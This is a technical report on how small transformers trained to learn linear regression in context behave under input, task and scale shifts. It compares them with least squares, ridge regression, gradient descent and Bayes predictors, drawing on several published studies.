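# How transformers trained to learn function classes in context behave outside their training distribution

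## How the models are trained, and which algorithms they are compared with

Large language models are capable of what is called in-context learning. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, can continue the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" with "dog". Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change when it does this, so anything specific to the task has to come from the prompt.

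The model has probably seen all three French words in training, and the two examples may have done little more than prompt it to use a skill it already had. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied learning from examples in a setting where anyone can check the answer. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind these language models, from scratch on regression problems, with no text. Each prompt lists inputs with their labels, all from one hidden function, followed by a last input whose label the model has to predict. The hidden function changes from prompt to prompt.

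Many later papers use the same test bed, largely because a transformer trained this way on linear functions predicts about as well as least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear function to data. This result doesn't establish that the network runs least squares, or something close to it, on every new prompt, because a predictor that only suits the training data can perform just as well on prompts like those in training. Much of the argument over whether the network has learned a general algorithm is therefore about what happens when the prompts change.

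In this report, in-context learning means predicting the label of a new input from example pairs in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. A function class is a set of functions, such as all linear functions of 20 variables. A task is the single function that determines the labels in a given prompt. In linear regression, the task is defined by a weight vector $w$, and the label of an input $x$ is $w^\top x$. The $k$ labelled pairs in the prompt are the context examples, and the unlabelled input is the query.

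### What counts as learning a function class

Garg and colleagues start from a distribution $D_X$ over inputs and a distribution $D_F$ over the functions in a class $F$. To make a prompt, they draw a function $f$ from $D_F$, draw $k+1$ inputs independently from $D_X$, and label all of them except the last:

$$P = (x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}})$$

A model $M$ in-context learns $F$ up to error $\epsilon$, with respect to $(D_F, D_X)$, if

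$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell\big(M(P), f(x_{\text{query}})\big)\big] \le \epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is a loss function, for regression the squared error.

The definition covers only how $M$ behaves, not how it was produced or how it works inside, so a ten-line program for least squares qualifies as an in-context learner of linear functions. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) makes this point and says the trained model is distinctive because the learner is itself the solution of an optimization problem over prompts. The paper therefore describes the training as "learning a learning algorithm". Its own definition is slightly stricter, requiring that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt length beyond which the expected error stays below $\eta + \varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is a floor that the model may never get under. This is closer to the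 ordinary meaning of learning, in which more data should help.

The error is an average over prompts from $D_F$ and $D_X$, so a model can meet this definition and still be very inaccurate on prompts that these distributions almost never produce. For this reason, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of in-context learning. In-distribution in-context learning requires accurate predictions when the function, the examples and the query all come from the training distributions. Distribution-independent in-context learning requires accurate predictions for every function in the class, every query in its domain, and every set of examples that uniquely determines the function. Least squares meets the second standard for linear functions. According to Naim and colleagues, the first, weaker standard prevails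 in the literature, so a claim that transformers "can learn linear functions" usually means only that they predict accurately on the training distributions.

### The standard model

For the main experiment, Garg and colleagues set the input dimension $d$ to 20 and draw both the inputs and the weight vector from the standard Gaussian $N(0, I_{20})$, whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The labels have no noise. The model is a GPT-2-type network with 12 layers, 8 attention heads, a 256-dimensional internal representation and 9.5 million parameters. It is tiny compared with language models, and training takes about seven hours on one consumer graphics card.

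Getting numbers into a language-model architecture takes some adaptation. Each label is a single number, so they pad it with zeros to length 20 and then send inputs and labels alike through a trainable linear map into the network. At the position of each input $x_i$ they read off the network's output and reduce it to one number, the prediction for $f(x_i)$. A GPT-type network only looks backwards, which means that this prediction can depend on the earlier pairs and on $x_i$ but never on the label that follows. One pass through a prompt therefore yields a whole series of predictions, the first with no examples to go on, the next with one, and so on up to 40. Training uses all of them. With $P^i$ for the part of the prompt that contains $i$ examples and the next input, the objective is

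$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} \ell\big(M_\theta(P^i), f(x_{i+1})\big)\right].$$

The models train for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, or 32 million prompts in total. Each prompt has new inputs and a new weight vector, so there are as many tasks as prompts. Because no prompt repeats, the models cannot overfit in the usual sense.

Garg and colleagues speed up training by starting with easier prompts, in which only the first 5 coordinates of the inputs differ from zero and each prompt has 11 pairs. Every 2,000 steps they add one coordinate and two pairs, until they reach 20 coordinates and 41 pairs. This warm-up takes 30,000 steps, or 6% of the training. At 20 dimensions, a model trained without it ends up about as accurate on ordinary prompts. Because of the warm-up, the training data include some prompts whose inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

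The reported error is the squared error divided by $d$. Here $d = 20$ and the labels have variance 20, so a model that always answers 0 has an error of 1. The transformer's error is 0.02 with 20 context examples and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares reaches exactly 0 at 20 examples, because 20 noiseless equations determine 20 unknowns. In the labels' own units, the transformer is typically off by 0.6 after 20 examples and by 0.1 after 40, while the labels have a standard deviation of about 4.5. Fewer than 20 examples don't fully determine $w$, and the transformer's error is close to that of least squares in that range too.

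The model does not work by looking up memorized weight vectors. Garg and colleagues calculated that if it stored all 32 million weight vectors from training and always picked the best match for the prompt, its error would still be about 0.22, because 32 million points are very sparse in 20 dimensions. They also trained a model on only 10,000 weight vectors. It came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted model, although the best stored match would have given an error of about 0.5. When the examples are held fixed, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query points almost exactly along $w$, or along the part of $w$ that the examples reveal. So something in the network combines the examples into an estimate of a weight vector that was not in its training data.

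It is less clear whether the transformers learn least squares, even without any distribution shift. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, repeated the set-up with the same 20 dimensions and 40 examples, and stress that the error levels off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. This gap is clear on a logarithmic plot, but on a linear plot an error of 0.0006 looks like 0. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested transformers of up to 64 layers on an easier problem, with 20 examples and only 5 unknowns. Going from 32 to 64 layers barely helped. The best models stopped at a mean squared error around $10^{-8}$, whereas gradient descent on the same problems reaches the limit of the computer's arithmetic, nearly a million times lower.

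This is good evidence against an exact implementation of a standard algorithm. It is weaker evidence about generality, since a least-squares program that rounds its answers to three digits would still work on any inputs. Liu and colleagues treat these as separate requirements, machine precision and numerical generality, and tests under distribution shift measure the second.

### The comparison algorithms

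Regression is convenient for studying which algorithm a network resembles, because statisticians have long known good algorithms for it. The natural algorithm for comparison depends on the setting. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, least squares recovers the hidden vector when there is no noise and there are enough well-conditioned examples, ridge regression is right for Gaussian weights with Gaussian noise, and gradient descent approximates the solution when computation is limited.

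$X$ is the $k \times d$ matrix whose rows are the example inputs, and $y$ is the column vector of their labels. Every method below except the general Bayes predictor estimates a weight vector $\hat w$ and predicts $\hat w^\top x_{\text{query}}$.

Least squares minimizes the squared error on the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{LS}} = X^{+}y, \qquad \text{which equals } (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y \text{ when } X^\top X \text{ is invertible.}$$

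When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the examples exactly, and the pseudoinverse $X^{+}$ selects the shortest. This vector is the projection of the true $w$ onto the span of the example inputs, so it matches $w$ within that span and is zero in every direction orthogonal to it. On the standard prompts, the method's expected normalized error is $1 - k/d$ up to $k = d$, so it is 0.5 after ten examples and 0 from twenty onwards.

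Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared length of the weights:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, most strongly in directions where the examples carry little information. This keeps label noise from producing very large weights.

The Bayes predictor is the rule with the lowest expected squared error when the distribution that generates the prompts is known. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) give the standard argument in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. For any given prompt, the prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is the mean of the label given everything in the prompt, $\hat y = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_{\text{query}}, \text{examples}]$. Predicting this mean for every prompt also minimizes the average error over prompts, which is the training loss. A flexible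 enough network with perfect training would therefore behave like the Bayes predictor for its training distribution.

That predictor depends on the training tasks. If the weights come from $N(0, \tau^2 I)$ and the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the predictor is ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. As the noise goes to zero, the penalty vanishes and the predictor becomes minimum-norm least squares. The result of Garg and colleagues is therefore what one should expect from good optimization on noiseless Gaussian tasks.

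The formula changes a great deal when training contains only a finite list of tasks $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, as in Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. The Bayes predictor then uses a weighted average of the listed vectors:

$$\hat w_{\text{Bayes}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

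The weight $p_i$ is large for tasks that fit the examples well and close to zero for tasks that fit badly. No method can do better than this one on tasks from the list. For any other task, it can only return a weighted average of vectors from the list, however many examples it is given.

The averaging estimator is the crude one:

$$\hat w_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i\, y_i.$$

This estimator needs no matrix inverse, which might make it easier for a network to represent. It is also the result of one step of gradient descent on the loss $\frac{1}{2k}\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$, starting from $w = 0$ with step size 1. Gradient descent is prominent in this debate because *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives a construction that makes one layer of linear attention (attention without the usual softmax) equivalent to one such step.

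Substituting $y_i = w^\top x_i$ into the averaging estimate gives $\big(\frac1k \sum_i x_i x_i^\top\big) w$. As the number of examples grows, the matrix in brackets approaches $\Lambda$, the covariance of the inputs, so the estimate approaches $\Lambda w$. With standard Gaussian inputs, $\Lambda$ is the identity and the estimate converges to $w$. Zhang and colleagues point out that with any other covariance, the single step converges to the wrong answer. Even with standard Gaussian inputs, it converges slowly. Its expected normalized error on the standard prompts is $(d+1)/k$, or about 0.53 after 40 examples, compared with 0.0006 for the transformer.

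Akyürek and colleagues compared trained transformers with these formulas by measuring the squared difference between two predictors' outputs, averaged over prompts. On noiseless problems in 8 dimensions, a 16-layer transformer stayed within 0.01 of least squares (per dimension) for almost any number of examples. It was much further from one step of gradient descent and from nearest neighbours, which predicts a label by averaging those of the closest examples. When trained on noisy data, the transformer always matched ridge regression best at the Bayes-optimal penalty, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. A one-layer transformer came closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor in absolute terms. Transformers with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest to least squares.

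Prompts with fewer than 8 examples are probably the most informative part of that comparison. Many linear functions fit such a prompt perfectly, so different learning rules give different predictions, and the transformer's predictions agreed with those of the solution with the shortest weight vector. However, the measure averages over prompts from the training distribution, so it doesn't show whether they would also agree outside it.

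### Why a low training loss leaves the algorithm open

Training changes a network only in response to its errors on training prompts. If two predictors give nearly the same outputs on nearly all of those prompts, they have nearly the same loss, so the loss is no basis for choosing between them. Their outputs on other prompts can differ by any amount.

In practice, training covers only a narrow region of inputs, even though a Gaussian can produce any input and so no prompt is strictly outside the training distribution. A standard Gaussian input in 20 dimensions has an average squared length of 20, and multiplying the inputs by three raises that average to 180. The chance that a single training input has a squared length of 180 or more is below one in $10^{25}$, and the whole training run contains about 1.3 billion inputs, so the model was never trained on one. Its behaviour on such inputs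 is a by-product of the architecture and whatever solution the optimizer found.

A case small enough for pencil and paper shows how far apart things can drift. Let $w = (2,3)$, with the context examples $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 5$ and the query $(2,1)$. The correct label is $2\cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 1 = 7$. Least squares has two equations for two unknowns, recovers $w$, and predicts 7. Averaging gives

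$$\hat w_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac12\big[2\,(1,0) + 5\,(1,1)\big] = (3.5,\ 2.5)$$

and so predicts 9.5.

Now triple all inputs and leave $w$ alone. The examples turn into $(3,0) \to 6$ and $(3,3) \to 15$, the query into $(6,3)$, and the correct label into 21. Least squares recovers the same $w$ and predicts 21. Averaging gives

$$\hat w_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac12\big[6\,(3,0) + 15\,(3,3)\big] = (31.5,\ 22.5)$$

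and predicts 256.5. Its estimate of the weights has grown ninefold, with one factor of three from the inputs and one from the labels, and the query contributes a third.

Averaging was inaccurate even on the original prompt, so a network that relied on it would have a high training loss. A method that is accurate on the training distribution but fails outside it, such as gradient descent with a fixed step size, is harder to detect. The averaging estimate is the first step of gradient descent on $\frac12\lVert Xw - y\rVert^2$ with step size $\frac12$. On the original prompt, the first three steps predict 9.5, 6.5 and 7.375, and by the twentieth step the prediction has settled at 7.004, which is practically the least-squares answer. On the tripled prompt, with the same step size, the first prediction is 256.5, the second is −2524.5, and each further step multiplies the error by about −11. The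 predictions diverge because gradient descent converges only if the step size is below $2/\sigma_{\max}^2$, a condition that Liu and colleagues cite, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $X$. Tripling the inputs cuts that limit by a factor of nine, here from 0.76 to 0.085. A programmer would choose a new step size for the new data, but a network that had learned a fixed step size in training would keep using it.

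The next table adds ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ and the Bayes predictor with noise variance 1 for a training list that contains only the tasks $(2,2)$ and $(1,3)$.

| Method | Original prompt (correct: 7) | Inputs tripled (correct: 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 7 | 21 |
| Gradient descent, 20 steps of size ½ | 7.004 | diverges |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 1$ | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Bayes predictor, two training tasks | 5.6 | 18.0 |
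| Averaging | 9.5 | 256.5 |

Ridge regression improves because larger inputs make a fixed penalty matter less. The Bayes predictor is wrong because the true task is not on its list of tasks. Larger inputs only concentrate its weight on the nearest task on the list, $(2,2)$, whose answer is 18.

Such comparisons cannot always identify the procedure a model uses. Hill and colleagues note that different procedures can produce the same predictor: gradient descent run to convergence ends at the least-squares solution, and training a linear model with noise added to its inputs can amount to ridge regression. Shifted prompts can separate predictors that differ on some prompts, but if two procedures give the same output on every prompt, one would have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

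### Which shifts, and what each algorithm would do

Garg and colleagues group their tests by what changes between training and test: the distribution of the inputs, the distribution of the functions, or the relation between the query and the example inputs. Some tests change two of these at once. For example, restricting the example inputs to one orthant, where the sign of every coordinate is fixed, changes their distribution and also separates them from the query. Garg and colleagues count noisy labels as a change of functions, but noise is easier to treat separately because it changes the best algorithm for comparison from least squares to ridge regression.

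An input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, changes the distribution of $x$ but not the rule from inputs to labels. A task shift changes the distribution of functions within the same class. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies this kind of shift by training on part of the space of linear tasks and testing on the rest. A function-class shift tests the model on a kind of function that was absent from training, such as quadratic functions for a model trained only on linear ones.

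A failure under input shift means something different from a failure under task shift. Weights and inputs are independent in training, so the input distribution $D_X$ cancels out of the Bayes predictor and appears in none of the formulas for least squares, ridge regression or the finite-list predictor. A network that had fully learned the Bayes predictor would keep applying the same formula under a pure input shift, so a network that fails there has departed from it. Under a task shift, the Bayes predictor for the training tasks can itself be wrong, and a network may fail precisely because it did what training rewarded.

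In the table below, $c$ is a scaling factor and $\lambda$ stays fixed. Labels are noiseless except in the row on noise. The Bayes predictor column assumes a finite list of training tasks. It also assumes that the true task is on that list, except in the last three rows, and that there are enough examples to tell the tasks apart, except in the row on orthogonal queries.

| Shift | Least squares | Ridge regression | Bayes predictor, finite list | Averaging |
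|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with covariance $\Lambda \ne I$, or from a subspace | Exact once the examples span the query | Close; directions with little variance shrink towards zero | Correct | Tends to $\Lambda w$, wrong however many examples |
| All inputs multiplied by $c$ | Exact from $k = d$ | Closer to least squares for $c > 1$, more shrinkage for $c < 1$ | Correct, with fewer examples for $c > 1$ | In the long run, weights too large by $c^2$ |
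| Examples in one orthant, query in another | Exact from $k = d$ | Close | Correct | Wrong, since the average of $xx^\top$ is no longer the identity |
| Query orthogonal to all examples | Predicts 0 | Predicts 0 | Blend of the listed tasks' answers | Predicts 0 |
| Noise in the labels | Error peaks near $k = d$ | Best possible for Gaussian tasks if $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ | Correct, but needs more examples | Some extra error, falling as $1/k$ |
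| More examples than in training | Stays exact | Shrinkage fades | Stays correct | Error keeps falling as $1/k$ |
| Weights multiplied by $c$ | Exact from $k = d$ | Same relative error | Cannot leave the range of the listed tasks | Same relative error |
| New weight vectors from outside the training tasks | Exact from $k = d$ | As accurate as for familiar tasks of the same size | Ends at the listed task that fits best | As accurate as for familiar tasks of the same size |
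| Functions of another class | Best linear fit to the examples | The same fit, slightly shrunk | Ends at the listed task that fits best | For standard Gaussian inputs, tends to the best linear fit |

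## Testing shifted and rescaled inputs

Garg and colleagues tested their standard model on prompts whose inputs differed from those in training. Except in the tests of scale, they kept the average squared length of the inputs at its training value of 20, so that changing the shape of the input distribution didn't also change the inputs' average size. This keeps the variance of the labels the same, so always answering 0 still gives an error of 1. For comparison, the model's usual error is 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

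### Skewed inputs and inputs from a subspace

A standard Gaussian spreads the inputs evenly over all directions. In the skewed test, the variance falls off as $1/i^2$ along 20 perpendicular axes with a random orientation, from 12.5 along the first axis to 0.03 along the twentieth. The first axis accounts for 63% of the total variance, and the last ten together account for 3%.

The transformer's error follows that of least squares up to 10 examples, including a sharp drop, and then levels off, while the least-squares error reaches 0 at 20. The early match rules out methods that assume the inputs are evenly spread. With unlimited examples, the averaging estimator would tend to $\Lambda w$, multiplying the weight on the first axis by 12.5 and giving a normalized error of about 84. The transformer must be correcting in some way for the spread of each prompt's inputs, which a trained single layer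 of linear attention does not do.

The plateau is harder to interpret. A model that got the first ten axes exactly right and ignored the other ten would have an error of only 0.03. So the error curve doesn't show whether the transformer has a sound method but too little precision to recover weights from tiny differences between inputs, or whether the method itself fails when the directions are this unequal.

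Garg and colleagues also drew all the inputs of a prompt, including the query, from a random 10-dimensional subspace. Their released code, *in context learning* (Tsipras and Garg, 2022), uses the same subspace for the whole evaluation, so the results come from a single random choice of subspace. Only the part of $w$ inside the subspace affects the labels, so least squares is exact from 10 examples onwards. The transformer's error is 0.036 with 10 examples, 0.0014 with 20 and 0.00057 with 40.

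Even least squares has an error of 0.5 after 10 examples on an ordinary prompt, so the model isn't just shrinking its predictions by a fixed amount for a given number of examples. It can't be relying on the textbook formula $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$ either, because $X^\top X$ has no inverse here, however many examples there are. Garg and colleagues point out that these inputs become linearly dependent after the tenth example, whereas training inputs do so only after the twentieth. They conclude that the network has a valid way to orthogonalize the inputs, that is, to separate what each input adds from what the others already cover.

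The warm-up with low-dimensional inputs is an exception, however. Between steps 10,000 and 12,000, about 128,000 prompts had 10 nonzero coordinates and 21 pairs, so they contained the same kind of dependence that the test introduces. But the nonzero coordinates were always the first ten, while the test uses a random subspace, and training continued for 470,000 steps after the warm-up with full 20-dimensional inputs.

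When Garg and colleagues trained models without the warm-up, they saw no qualitative difference under most shifts either, though these models did slightly better on skewed inputs. Their published curves for this comparison cover ordinary prompts, skewed inputs and different orthants, but not the subspace test, so the warm-up could still explain part of the success there.

### Queries unlike the examples

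A network could also partly succeed by copying the labels of the examples most similar to the query. To test for this, Garg and colleagues drew a random pattern of 20 signs for each prompt and gave every example input those signs, so that all the examples lay in one orthant. The query was still an ordinary Gaussian input, so it fell in the same orthant only about once in a million prompts. The transformer's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, far below that of nearest neighbours.

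The paper states that the mismatch does not affect the model. This slightly overstates the result, since the errors are three and seven times those on ordinary prompts. Still, the test is harder than it looks. When all inputs have the same sign pattern, the average of $xx^\top$ is about 13 along the diagonal of the orthant and 0.36 in every perpendicular direction, which would give the averaging estimator an error of 7.7. Only the combination of inputs in a prompt is unusual. Each example input on its own follows the training distribution exactly, because giving random signs to the coordinates of a Gaussian input produces another Gaussian input.

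In another test, the query is perpendicular to all the examples, of which there can be at most 19. The examples then contain no information about the query's label, so the best answer is 0. The transformer's answers were close to 0, with an error near 1, and even a model with 0.2 million parameters reached the optimum. This is a weak test because a network that has learned nothing also answers 0, as does every comparison algorithm except the Bayes predictor for a finite list of tasks.

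A more informative test uses one of the examples as the query. The transformer's error was then 0.001 with 10 or 20 examples and 0.0005 with 40. Ten examples don't determine the label of a new query, so the model clearly uses the fact that this query's label is among them. Averaging would have an error of almost 7 with 10 examples. Copying the nearest example's label would give no error in this test, but copying from neighbours does badly when the examples and the query lie in different orthants.

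### Changes of scale

Garg and colleagues then multiplied all inputs of a prompt by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3, and in a separate test multiplied the weight vector by the same factors. Either change multiplies the labels by the same factor, and least squares stays exact. With 40 examples, the transformer's errors at these four scales were 0.30, 0.013, 0.043 and 0.58 for the rescaled inputs, and 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016 and 0.0278 for the rescaled weights. Since the labels change in the same way in both tests, their size can't be the main cause of the larger errors with rescaled inputs.

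The normalization determines whether an error of 0.30 is better or worse than always predicting 0. For linear functions, Garg and colleagues define only one divisor, $d$, which stays at 20 when the inputs shrink. At a third of the usual scale, the labels have a variance of only 20/9, so always predicting 0 gives an error of 1/9, or about 0.11, and the transformer's error is nearly three times that. If the errors were divided by the actual variance of the labels, predicting 0 would give an error of 1, and the transformer would do much better than that. Garg and colleagues do normalize errors this way for more complex function classes, which leaves some doubt, but division by $d$ is the more natural reading for linear functions, and the table assumes it.

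| Change | Transformer's error | Error of always answering 0 | Transformer's error as a share of label variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.06% |
| Weights × 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| Weights × 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| Weights × 2 | 0.0016 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Weights × 3 | 0.0278 | 9 | 0.3% |
| Inputs × 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 270% |
| Inputs × 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 5.2% |
| Inputs × 2 | 0.043 | 4 | 1.1% |
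| Inputs × 3 | 0.58 | 9 | 6.4% |

By this measure, the transformer does worst on small inputs, although its raw error is lower there (0.30) than on tripled inputs (0.58). It also doesn't behave like ridge regression with a fixed penalty or gradient descent with a fixed step size and number of steps. On small inputs, both methods give answers too close to 0, but unlike the transformer, neither does worse on average than always answering 0. On tripled inputs, gradient descent would diverge, whereas the transformer's error is only 6% of the label variance.

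Rarity in training doesn't explain the pattern either. About three in ten million training inputs are as short as the average input in the 1/3 test, so the whole run included a few hundred of them. It included none as long as the average tripled input, yet the model handled tripled inputs much better.

The model performs better when only the query is rescaled. Garg and colleagues kept the examples fixed and found little increase in error when they doubled the query or divided it by up to 16. Beyond that range, accuracy declined slowly. This suggests that most of the error comes from rescaling the examples. The network has to work out the weights from them, and their scale enters that calculation more than once.

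Hill and colleagues repeated the test with all inputs scaled by factors from 0.5 to 10. The error of their transformer grew rapidly outside the training scale, while that of least squares and ridge regression stayed nearly flat. This growth somewhat overstates the loss of accuracy, because they plot the raw squared error, which rises a hundredfold at a factor of 10 even if the error relative to the labels stays the same. Training a transformer on a mixture of scales 1, 2 and 3 reduced the problem substantially, so the architecture can evidently handle more than one scale when trained to do so. One can also undo a known change of scale by hand.

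### Model size and random seed

Garg and colleagues trained models with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters on problems with 10 to 50 dimensions. Larger models were more accurate on ordinary prompts, and size often helped more on shifted ones. With skewed inputs, or with examples and query in different orthants, error usually fell considerably as the models grew, even where it barely changed on ordinary prompts. With rescaled inputs, error showed no clear trend with model size.

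*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) shows the same effect in a case that can be followed mathematically. A one-layer linear transformer estimates the coefficients of a regression problem by applying its layer several times. Training it with more applications of the layer brings its solution closer to a general gradient-descent solver and lowers the error outside the training distribution, even though the training loss was already zero with fewer.

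Results under some shifts also depend on the random seed. Garg and colleagues trained three models for each problem size, differing only in the seed. The three had similar errors on ordinary prompts and under most shifts. Under skewed inputs and different orthants, their errors differed widely from 30 dimensions upwards, and on rescaled inputs they differed even with 10 dimensions. The exact figures for rescaled inputs are therefore best read as results for one model, and another run might well change them. The differences also show that training runs with nearly the same loss ended in solutions that behave differently on shifted inputs.

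### Inputs far from the training data

*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) argues that if two models both minimize the training loss perfectly, many shifts will not reveal a difference between them, and that the shifts that do are those that put much more weight on inputs that were very unlikely in training. The paper chooses its shifts on this basis.

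One study trained models on standard Gaussian inputs in 10 dimensions, then shifted the mean of every coordinate of the examples and query from 0 to 2 (a mild shift) or 4 (a severe one). The rule from inputs to labels stayed the same, so least squares remained the right method for noiseless labels. The study compared transformers of 12 and 16 layers with a simpler model that applies the same small network to each example, averages the results and combines the average with the query. Averaging makes this model's predictions independent of the order of the examples, as they should be in regression.

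Despite this built-in advantage, the simpler network was less accurate than the transformers on ordinary prompts. Under the mild shift, its errors became erratic, while the transformers got worse more gradually. Under the severe shift, neither kind of network could learn from the examples. The results were similar with and without label noise. A model's rank on ordinary prompts did not predict its rank on shifted ones.

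The severe failure is surprising because the shifted problem is easier in one respect. When every coordinate is centred on 4, about 94% of the label variance comes from the term $w^\top\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean input, and this term is the same for all inputs in a prompt. With a reasonable number of examples, averaging their labels would therefore predict the query's label with an error of only 6% or 7% of the label variance.

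But the shift also makes the inputs longer. Their average squared length rises from 10 to 50 in the mild case and to 170 in the severe one, making them about 2.2 and 4.1 times as long. The largest factor Garg and colleagues tried was 3. So the failure could come from the inputs' length, their nearly identical directions, or both. Rescaling the shifted inputs to their usual length would separate the two possible causes.

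### Training on half of the input space

Hill and colleagues changed the training data instead. They picked a random 10-dimensional subspace $A$ and projected every training input onto it, but kept the rest of the set-up the same. The weight vectors were still ordinary 20-dimensional Gaussians. The researchers then tested the trained model on inputs from $A$, from its complement $B$ (the 10 dimensions perpendicular to $A$), and from the full space.

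The transformer did well on inputs from $A$, but its error was much larger on inputs from $B$, and it failed on the full space too. A transformer trained on $A$ with noisy labels also had a much larger error on $B$.

The test on $B$ is unusually well controlled, because a rotation turns prompts from $A$ into prompts from $B$. The inputs have the same average length, number of dimensions and even spread, and their labels have the same variance. Least squares gives the same predictions after any rotation of the inputs and weights, so it is exactly as accurate on $B$ as on $A$. The full-space test changes more, because it doubles both the average squared length of the inputs and the number of unknowns.

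To see how the failure sets in, Hill and colleagues blended the two parts of each test input:

$$x_i(t) = t\,P_A x_i + (1-t)\,P_B x_i, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the projections onto the two subspaces. At $t=1$ the input is of the training kind, and at $t=0$ it lies entirely in $B$. The error rose gradually as $t$ fell. The inputs are somewhat shorter in the middle of this range, with half the usual squared length at $t = 0.5$, but they are back to full length at $t=0$, where the model fails completely.

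The unfamiliar part of the input affects the transformer's prediction. Hill and colleagues compared the transformer with a control that ignores this part. The control runs least squares on the same prompts with the original labels, but with every input projected onto $A$. It also makes errors, because the projection removes information that affects the labels. Inputs from $B$ project to zero, so the control always predicts 0 for them. The transformer's errors did not match the control's, which is evidence against the idea that it runs least squares on only the familiar part of the input.

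Even without a shift, these transformers have errors several orders of magnitude larger than those of least squares, but only once there are enough examples to determine the weights. Training for two or three times as many steps did not appreciably change this gap. Hill and colleagues regard it as a more basic objection to the least-squares hypothesis than the failures under shift. But the error of their ridge regression baseline also stayed orders of magnitude above that of least squares, and ridge regression works on inputs from any subspace, so the gap has little bearing on how general the model's method is.

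### Why one subspace test succeeds and the other fails

Both experiments test a model on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace, and the test prompts are of the same kind apart from a factor of $\sqrt2$ in scale. Garg and colleagues trained their model on inputs from all directions, whereas Hill and colleagues trained theirs on inputs from ten dimensions and tested it on inputs outside those dimensions.

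Restricting the inputs to half of the directions changes only how they combine, since each input still resembles those from training, and training covered every direction. Even the combination is not entirely new, because ordinary training prompts with fewer than 20 examples also leave some directions uncovered.

The training loss doesn't depend on what the network does with inputs outside the training subspace $A$. For any network $f$, we can build a second network $g$ that projects all inputs onto $A$ and then applies $f$. The projection doesn't change the training prompts, so $f$ and $g$ have the same loss, even if they differ greatly on inputs from $B$. Training data from $A$ alone therefore can't favour a network that handles $B$ correctly, so if training produces one, the architecture or the optimizer must be responsible.

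Hill and colleagues used the same warm-up, in which some coordinates of each input are zero. Setting coordinates of a vector in $A$ to zero generally moves it out of $A$, so their description, taken literally, means that inputs in the first 6% of training had components in $B$. If so, this brief exposure wasn't enough to make the model work on inputs in $B$.

Hill and colleagues explain the earlier success differently. They suggest that the shift which Garg and colleagues tested probably caused no trouble because it lay between the examples and the query, and not between training and test. This fits the orthant test but not the subspace test, where the examples and the query come from the same distribution and that distribution differs from training. Whether single inputs remain familiar accounts better for the results as a whole:

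| Test | Each input on its own | Inputs of one prompt together | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in one orthant | Exactly as in training | All share the same signs | Close to least squares, with errors 3 to 7 times the usual |
| Random subspace after full-space training | Familiar directions, slightly more varied lengths | Linearly dependent after 10 examples | Close to least squares |
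| Skewed covariance | Familiar directions, much more varied lengths | Very uneven spread | Levels off after 10 examples |
| All inputs × 3 | Longer than any in training | Usual spread, apart from size | Error of 0.58, or 6% of label variance |
| Mean of each coordinate moved to 4 | Longer than any in training | Almost parallel | Fails |
| Complement of the training subspace | Unfamiliar directions, usual lengths | Usual spread, after a rotation | Fails |

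The table also shows that familiarity is a matter of degree. Tripled inputs are as unlike the training data as any others in the table, yet the model still explains most of the variance in their labels.

The model's failure on $B$ may begin before any regression starts. Inputs enter the network through a trained linear map, which may garble directions it never had to represent. Hill and colleagues do find that prompts from $B$ lack a "spectral signature", a pattern in the network's internal activations that training prompts have. If the prompts from $B$ were first rotated into $A$, they would be ordinary training prompts and the model would succeed. But $B$ is still a fair test of whether the model has learned least squares, because rotating the inputs does not change the predictions of least squares. A model that depends on the rotation has at best learned least squares for inputs from $A$,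 which is a much narrower skill than least squares in 20 dimensions.

### Choosing shifts that separate the two cases

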